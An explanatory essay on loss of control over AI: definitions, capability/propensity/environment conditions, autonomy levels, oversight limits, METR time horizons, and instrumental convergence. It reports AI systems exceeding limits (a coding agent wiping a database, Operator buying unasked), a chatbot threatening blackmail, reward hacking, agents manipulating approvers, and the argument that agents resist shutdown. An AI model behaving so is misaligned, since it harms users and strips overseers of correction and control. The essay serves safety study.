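# Loss of control over superintelligent AI: how autonomy and unpredictable jumps in capability affect the risk

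## What losing control of an AI system means

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible. No AI system has yet caused this. Researchers fear it most from superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, which does not yet exist. But AI systems already do more and more without a person approving each step, and their abilities are growing fast, in ways that even their developers find hard to predict. Many researchers think these two trends lead towards loss of control.

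### How developers make AI systems, and some terms

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, together with the software around them. A model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights) determine its output. In pre-training, billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound pass through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of output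 more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Last, they connect the model to tools so that it can search the web or run code. Developers shape the model's tendencies indirectly, through examples and scores rather than explicit rules, and they cannot fully predict what the model will do afterwards.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and choosing its own next action. A system that compares flights, fills in the booking form and pays is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is hardly one. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person approving or checking it. People largely choose how much autonomy a system has. For example, they can have the same agent ask for confirmation before each payment or pay without asking.

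Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the ability and the chance. An agent with access to a company's files has the capability to delete them, and its propensity determines whether it does so when they stand in the way of finishing its task. Misalignment is a propensity to act against the intentions of a system's developers, its users or society. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them, a threat that no one had intended. These terms describe a system's outputs and their consequences, and do not imply that it is conscious.

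Oversight covers the ways people watch, check, correct or stop an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a control loop from engineering. The loop has three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. People lose control if any of these fails, for example if nobody reads the system's logs or if the off switch works an hour too late.

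Control is also different from alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend stays controllable. A misaligned system may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough, so misalignment is a reason to worry about control but doesn't prove that anyone has lost it.

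### How bad, and how lasting

The opening definition follows Bengio and colleagues, who describe systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The 2025 edition of their report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, objected that this left unclear whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The newer wording includes those cases, although the glossary of the 2026 edition keeps the old phrase.

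Other official definitions use different criteria. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, bases its definition on oversight that fails to constrain an autonomous AI, and found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Read literally, the European wording covers things that already happen. For example, a user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the goods, although OpenAI had trained it to ask first.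 The user had failed to direct it reliably, but hardly anyone would call the result a loss of control in the sense that frightens people.

To sort such cases, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the consequences of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control by grading the outcomes on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

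Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One example is a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The example is a fictional scenario called CyberChain Reaction, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people finally pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The example is human extinction, which would leave nobody to regain control. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the bounded range and four in the strict one.

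None of them is as mild as a deviation, which is the main reason Stix and colleagues give for not counting deviation as loss of control at all. They draw the line at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold that the US government uses for events of national importance. The cheapest scenario comes to some $30 billion and the dearest, extinction, to $550 trillion. Damage of *d* dollars then scores

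100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that the $1.4 billion line sits at 62 and extinction at 100, although the second sum is almost 400,000 times the first.

The weakness of Stix and colleagues' chart is that it uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both scales, and the chart does not distinguish a huge but brief disaster from a small one that nobody can stop. A self-copying program that does little damage but that no one can remove would count as a loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but only as a deviation under the dollar threshold. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be the ideal measure and invite others to find a better one.

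The lower boundary is still useful because it stops people from counting every database an AI deletes as a loss of control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, similarly distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings. Such acts may still be early warnings.

Chin and colleagues raise a different objection to the usual definitions, which is that most authors never explain what control is before discussing its loss. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people have long been able to lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and can do so without any AI gaining control of anything. This is too broad for a question about systems that escape everyone's control, but their observation that control always belongs to someone, and at some level,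 is useful. The owner of the deleted database lost control of the coding system for a while, but other people still had control of it, and getting it back was simple.

### Three conditions

Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control requires three things together: the capability to undermine human control, the propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity.

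The capabilities that could let an AI system escape human control include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving people, predicting what they believe, persuading them, recognising when it is being tested, disabling monitors, and copying itself to other computers. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but well short of what a loss of control would require.

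An AI system's tendency to undermine control can arise in two ways. A person may direct the system to do so, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of control. More researchers worry about misalignment, in which the tendency develops during training without anyone intending it.

The deployment environment consists of what the system is connected to and what it may do there. Bengio and colleagues divide it into criticality (the importance of the surrounding systems, such as a power grid), access (the channels through which the AI can affect the world) and permissions (the actions it is authorized to take). An agent that can rent cloud computers has an opportunity to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Because people decide most of this directly, Stix and colleagues advise governments to start with the deployment environment rather than wait until researchers agree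 on which capabilities are dangerous.

If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one of them should prevent a loss of control. But the conditions are not independent. A system that is good at hacking or persuasion can widen its own access, so a restrictive environment protects less against it than against a weaker system. Stix and colleagues also doubt that misalignment is necessary. They think a malfunction in a highly capable system with wide permissions could set off a catastrophe too, in which case even perfect alignment would not end the risk.

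*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers a similar set of three factors, drawn from theories of crime: motive, capability, and absent or ineffective control. For the third factor, Bengio and colleagues look at the system's surroundings, while the behavioural framework measures the model's own ability to get past its monitors by concealment, persuasion or sabotage. Both belong in the account because monitoring may be absent, or the model may be able to evade it.

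Much of the disagreement among experts is about these conditions. Some think an outcome as extreme as human extinction is plausible. Others argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### From Turing to government reports

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage one should "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places these remarks near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The mathematician I. J. Good made the worry more specific in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities,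 the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good called such a machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo notes that people who quote the sentence often leave out this condition and the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

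In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system far beyond human intelligence would probably follow soon after the first to match it. He also argued that almost any goal would give such a system reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. He concluded that people would have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence existed, and would not get a second try.

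Within a decade the subject had moved into government documents. The declaration from the Bletchley Park summit listed issues of control among the risks of the most advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and the European code of practice now names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The European definition and that of Bengio and colleagues leave out superintelligence, though Stix and colleagues find that some researchers still tie loss of control to it. Under the official definitions, superintelligence is the extreme case of meeting the capability condition, but a less capable system might also meet it.

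### Two claims about autonomy and pace

The view that autonomy and fast progress raise the risk combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Both extend to systems that don't exist yet, which limits what experiments can settle. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated the evidence overall "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over from the laboratory to real use. Only one was sound enough for a firm verdict, and it found evidence against the property it tested, situational awareness, which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the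 findings are already old. Uuk and colleagues add that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. That is fair, but the same argument could excuse any lack of evidence, so it is all the more important to say beforehand what would count against each claim.

The first claim is that autonomy removes human checks and lets errors do more damage. A person who approves each payment can stop a wrong one, whereas an agent that makes 500 payments on its own can repeat the same mistake 500 times before anybody looks. Autonomy changes the deployment environment by adding permissions and reducing oversight, and it would do so even if AI stopped improving. The claim would be much weaker if human approval caught few errors, because removing it would then make little difference. It would also be weaker if automatic monitors stopped harmful actions as reliably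 as people do, or if tight limits on access kept the damage small however long an agent worked alone. In each case, highly autonomous agents should cause no more serious or lasting harm than closely supervised ones doing the same work.

The second claim is that when AI capabilities improve quickly and unexpectedly, developers are left with safeguards built for a weaker system. Every safeguard depends on an assumption about what the system can do. A test for dangerous behaviour, for instance, is reliable only if the model cannot tell the test from real use. If the next model can, the test's results no longer mean much. Speed and surprise are separate problems. Developers may have too little time to respond to rapid progress even if forecasters predicted it, and when progress is slow, they still won't know to prepare for an ability nobody foresaw. Accurate forecasts of specific abilities would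 count against the claim. So would tests that regularly revealed dangerous abilities before release, safeguards that worked on the next generation of models without redesign, or defences that improved as quickly as the systems they guard against, perhaps because developers used the same AI to build them.

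## How autonomy removes the chances to step in, and how much of it AI systems now have

Suppose a company asks an AI system to cut its data storage costs. The system makes a plan, then repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result. If a person approves every step, they first read the plan, which is to delete backups that nobody has opened for a year, and can object that the law requires the company to keep some of them. If they miss the problem then, they get another chance when the system asks to delete a folder called "tax records". Even if they approve that deletion by mistake, they see the result and can stop the system before it deletes the next folder.

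An autonomous agent goes through the same cycle alone. It drafts the plan, deletes one folder after another, checks its work by looking at the storage bill, and carries on because the bill has gone down. Its check relies on the same understanding of the task that produced the mistake, and nothing in the cycle supplies the missing fact about the law. The company finds out when an auditor asks for the records. An ordinary misunderstanding is enough to cause this damage, though a misaligned system could also do it on purpose. In both cases, autonomy has removed the same chances to stop it.

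### Five levels of autonomy

Most real systems fall between these extremes. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels, named after the user's remaining role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to help companies sort their own agents by risk. It traces the idea to a scale older than AI agents, the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank made for the remote control of undersea equipment.

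| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks, or suggests an action | Directs all the work and approves each suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Does its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
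| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses when the agent asks |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. At level 3, the agent proposes a plan, and the user can tell it to leave out the statistics for now. At level 4, the agent displays its plan without inviting comments and interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password or a choice of format. At level 5, the user receives a finished report. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, which supports their main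 argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

Feng and colleagues' scale rates the autonomy a system is designed to have, but a system can act with more. They place OpenAI's Operator at level 2, yet it exceeded the autonomy its designers intended when it bought goods that its user had only asked it to find. An overseer therefore also needs to know how a system behaves in use.

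Feng and colleagues' definition of a user includes other AI agents. An agent could therefore ask its user to approve all its actions, and so count as level 1, without a human seeing any of them. The risk of losing control depends on how far the nearest human is from the action.

The proposed test of an agent's level is less convincing than the scale. Testers would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increase user involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeded with no help would count as level 5. But this measures what the agent can do alone, which the scale was meant to separate from the autonomy its developers give it.

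### What the agent can reach

How much harm an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only use a calculator, so it is highly autonomous but nearly harmless. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write to a company's files is more dangerous, even if it often stops to ask.

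Bengio and colleagues describe a deployment environment by three features that fill this gap. In the storage example, access determines whether the agent can reach the backups. Permissions determine whether it may delete them outright or only move them to a folder that empties after 30 days. Criticality depends on whose backups they are, since losing a hospital's patient records would be far worse than losing a marketing department's slides from last year.

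The 30-day folder lets the agent work alone but restores a chance to step in after it acts. People can therefore give an agent a good deal of autonomy and stay in control if its actions are reversible and somebody notices the bad ones in time. But a single new permission can undo a careful design. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding something like a tool for changing databases.

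### Speed, numbers and copies

Even reversible actions need someone to reverse them, and an agent can act faster than people can react. If an agent takes one action a second, and a person needs ten minutes to read an alert, understand it and reach the off switch, the agent will take 600 more actions first. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

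People want autonomous agents because of this same speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models internally, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. If the engineer had insisted on approving every test, more jobs would have crashed while Claude waited.

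Numbers are a separate problem, because even slow agents produce too much to check if there are enough of them. Take 1,000 agents that each perform 60 actions an hour, day and night, and suppose that one action in 100,000 is a harmful error. Then

1,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,440,000 actions a day,

1,440,000 ÷ 100,000 = 14.4 harmful errors a day.

If 1,000 agents take 60,000 actions an hour, reviewers who together check 100 an hour see 0.17% of them. If one person can check 100 actions an hour, checking them all would take 600 people at any moment, or 1,800 a day in eight-hour shifts. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers who check 100 random actions an hour would find a harmful one about every six weeks, and about 600 harmful actions would happen in that time.

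The error rate here is made up, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. At a tenth of that rate, the agents would still make about ten harmful errors a week, and the reviewers would find one roughly every 14 months.

A sensible company would have software pick out the riskiest 1% of actions, such as payments and deletions, instead of choosing at random. That would leave 600 an hour, which six people could read in full. This is the best way to handle so many actions, but it works only if the harmful ones are among those selected. Feng and colleagues count this among the open problems of level 4, since an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not recognise which ones are consequential. Deleting a year-old backup, for example, can look like routine cleanup.

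The calculation also treats errors as independent, as they more or less would be among 1,000 people with different training and habits. The daily number would then stay between about 7 and 22 on about 19 days out of 20. But copies of one model share the same weights, and so the same flaws. They might all work perfectly until a supplier changes the format of its invoices, and then all make the same harmful payment. If this happened once every ten weeks, the average would still be about 14 errors a day, but all 1,000 could arrive within an hour, which may be too many for a company that can cope with 14 a day.

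One advantage of shared flaws is that a single correction fixes every copy, whereas a thousand careless employees would each need retraining. This helps less if nobody notices the flaw before it causes damage, and people are less likely to notice it in time if the automatic monitor is a copy of the same model and has the same blind spots.

### How much work AI companies delegate

The companies that build these systems are also among their heaviest users. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

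Anthropic acknowledges the limits of these figures. The 80% figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than from people. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. The eightfold figure measures quantity, and the company says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this was somewhat too high.

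None of these numbers measures autonomy directly. Someone who asks for a function and reads every line before merging it still controls the result, even though the AI wrote the code. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, which could mean anything from level 2 to level 4. The rate at which staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task is better evidence, and it fell steadily over the year before the report. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months.

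Anthropic takes the trend to mean that Claude writes working code, which is probably the main explanation. But another Claude model judged the sessions, and it counted a session as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. Engineers who stopped reading carefully would also make fewer corrections, so the figures cannot fully separate better work from weaker supervision, and both may well be happening.

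Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. If each engineer merges eight times as many lines but spends the same time reading, each line gets an eighth of the attention. The real drop is smaller because engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it. But to give each line as much attention as before, they would have to spend eight times as long reading, or read faster.

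Reading less of the code that a language model writes is only partly comparable to relying on a compiler, which translates readable code into machine instructions. Programmers stopped checking those instructions decades ago and could then build larger systems that still behaved more or less as intended. But a compiler follows rules that people wrote and can test, whereas a language model may interpret a request in a way that nobody expected. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

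OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a similar change. It says that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. It also says that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a model. But using several agents at once makes oversight harder, because a person who runs five can watch each for at most a fifth of the time.

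### Whether a human approver helps

All of this assumes that a person with a chance to stop a harmful action will take it. Critics object that requiring a person's approval before the system acts, known as keeping a human in the loop, often does little to prevent harm. People come to trust a machine that is usually right and approve its proposals without much thought, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and about a misaligned agent that exploits it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. If the critics are right, removing the approval step should add little risk.

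Approvers stop paying attention when harmful actions are rare. A person who reviews one action a minute handles 480 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the person meets a harmful one about once in 208 shifts, which is most of a working year. Hardly anyone could stay alert for that long when "yes" is almost always the right answer.

Anthropic also has some evidence about what human reviewers miss. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before the change goes in. In a test on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some of the best engineers in the field had missed these bugs, and about two thirds would have got past the automated reviewer as well. The test covered only bugs that people had missed, so it doesn't measure how many they caught.

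So the objection is right about routine approvals. When a user stops reading requests and approves everything, a level 4 agent becomes in practice a level 5 agent, even though nobody has changed a setting or decided to give it more autonomy. Feng and colleagues make a related point about AI companies' safety policies, which often focus on whether a system could do something dangerous entirely by itself. They argue that the risk is about the same if the agent needs only one easy click from a person.

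The approval step is still useful even when the approver is bored, because it slows the agent to human speed and so limits how much it can do before someone notices a problem. Once the first harm comes to light, the approver can start refusing requests, whereas a company with 1,000 unattended agents must find and stop them all. The objection is a reason to ask people less often and about more important things, since they will give more thought to five requests a day to delete data permanently than to 480 requests covering every kind of action.

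Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human involvement may make some work worse, because a user who cannot understand very complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Such cases should become more common as AI systems become more capable, leaving a choice between an approver who doesn't understand the work and no approver. The human check is therefore weakest for the most capable systems, which people most need to control.

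### How METR measures what agents can do alone

How much work people could delegate to an AI agent depends on how long a task it can finish without help. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

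METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. The AI agent then attempts every task six times. Staff look for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the test was meant to measure, and rescore those attempts where necessary.

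Next METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the model's 50% time horizon, the probability of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *b* determines how steeply the curve falls. Because the formula uses logarithms, what counts is how many times longer or shorter than the horizon a task is. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. For a model with a horizon of two hours and *b* = 0.7, the curve passes through 80% at about half an hour and through 20% at about eight hours. The same model therefore has a two-hour or a half-hour horizon, depending on how reliable it has to be.

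The time horizon is measured in the hours a human expert would need for a task, not the hours an agent runs on its own. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The work within a task must also be connected, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as doing a 1,000-hour task.

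METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives some of the figures in between.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
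|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Leading public model | about 1 hour | Kinniment and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | Anthropic |
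| November 2026 | Leading public model | up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues |

The doubling time has also shortened. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and later about every four, and Kinniment and colleagues now estimate about 3.6 months. At the seven-month rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026. It grew to 27 hours instead, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, somewhat longer than METR's estimate. However, METR changed its tasks during that period, so the first and last measurements are not strictly comparable.

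Bengio and colleagues were much more cautious in February 2026, judging that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. In the same month, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the difference probably comes from the requirement that agents complete tasks reliably, since a stricter standard greatly shortens the horizon, and some of it from the time a large review takes to cover the newest models. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at nearly the same rate as the 50% one. If the half-hour horizon also grew at that rate, it would have reached nearly three hours by November. The February judgement is now out of date for self-contained technical tasks,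 though it may still hold for running a long and untidy project.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The individual numbers are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. Few of METR's tasks are that long, and for many of the long ones METR has only guessed how long a human would take. In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, which raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May that was already too few, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until it had harder tasks.

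METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, the true value of a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The blogger could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time might be wrong too.

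In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tests the logistic curve's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on the apparent speed of progress up to early 2025, when models were moving through the easier range. It casts less doubt on the rise since then, because the assumption holds fairly well for tasks of an hour or more.

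A more serious weakness is that METR's tasks are artificial: they are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart online often suggest AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, a reading METR rejects. METR's human testers know little about the surrounding project, so the hours it assigns to tasks are closer to what a new contractor would need than an experienced employee. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

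The research organisation Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. Results are weaker for work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

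Anthropic's evidence on judgement is more mixed. Models are getting better at suggesting what to do after a researcher has taken a wrong turn, but good researchers still choose better when their work is going well. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's, five months later, in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

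Figures from inside AI companies suggest how large the gap is between test tasks and real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% figure roughly implies a 50% time horizon of just under three hours on real research, about a ninth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap. At 80% success, its METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates come from converting scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities into time horizons, not from METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

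These criticisms show that agents can do less on their own than the headline number implies, which is some comfort if the fear is that they will soon run whole organisations. It is less comforting for oversight, because a time horizon measures how often an agent succeeds, not what happens when it fails. METR does not report horizons even at 99% reliability, because that would take many more tasks and very short ones, while the harmful error in the earlier calculation happens only once in 100,000 actions. An agent can also do harm on a task far beyond its horizon if someone lets it try. If a person gives a 27-hour task to an agent with a 27-hour horizon and looks only at the end, the agent may finish within a day. The person then has more than three working days' worth of work to check, and there is about an even chance that the agent has failed the task.

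## Why an autonomous system might act against its overseers

An agent that deletes tax records because it doesn't know the law has made a mistake, and it will stop if somebody tells it to. An agent whose goal gives it a reason not to stop is more dangerous. Bostrom's claim that almost any goal would lead to such resistance rests on an argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012. Its name, instrumental convergence, refers to the intermediate goals that very different AI systems would share, according to a wiki entry, the EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*. The argument runs as follows:

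1. A sufficiently advanced agent has some final goal and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. For almost any final goal, the agent will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources such as money and computing power.
3. People who can switch the agent off, retrain it or limit its access can take these things away.
4. So a sufficiently advanced agent will tend to resist such interference, unless its final goal gives it a reason to accept it.

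An agent that raises money for a charity will raise nothing in April if the charity switches it off in March, so its fundraising goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death. But if its goal is to raise money only for as long as the charity wants it to, a shutdown doesn't conflict with that goal. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether developers can reliably build in that condition.

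### A theorem about randomly drawn goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave "almost any goal" an exact meaning in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They consider an agent that moves between the states of a simple world, receives a reward that depends on the state, and always takes the best possible course. If the agent cares about the long run, and one action leaves open every kind of outcome that another does and more, then the first action is at least as good for most ways of assigning rewards to the outcomes. "Most" means at least half of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards.

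In a small case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, S, or stay on and choose between three others, A, B and C. Take any four different rewards. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and S gets the highest reward in 6 of these. The agent accepts shutdown in those 6 cases and stays on in the other 18, so

P(stays on) = 18 / 24 = 3/4.

If staying on leads to *n* possible outcomes, shutting down leads to one, and each is equally likely to be the best, then the probability that staying on is better is *n* / (*n* + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes. The calculation does not assume that the system wants to survive. Staying on is usually better because the best outcome is probably in the larger group.

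Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over randomly drawn goals. By this measure, the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be best. In a counterexample in their appendix, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is more often the best.

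### How far the argument reaches

Real AI systems do not always find the best course of action, although the theorem assumes they do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to agents that come close enough to the best possible score.

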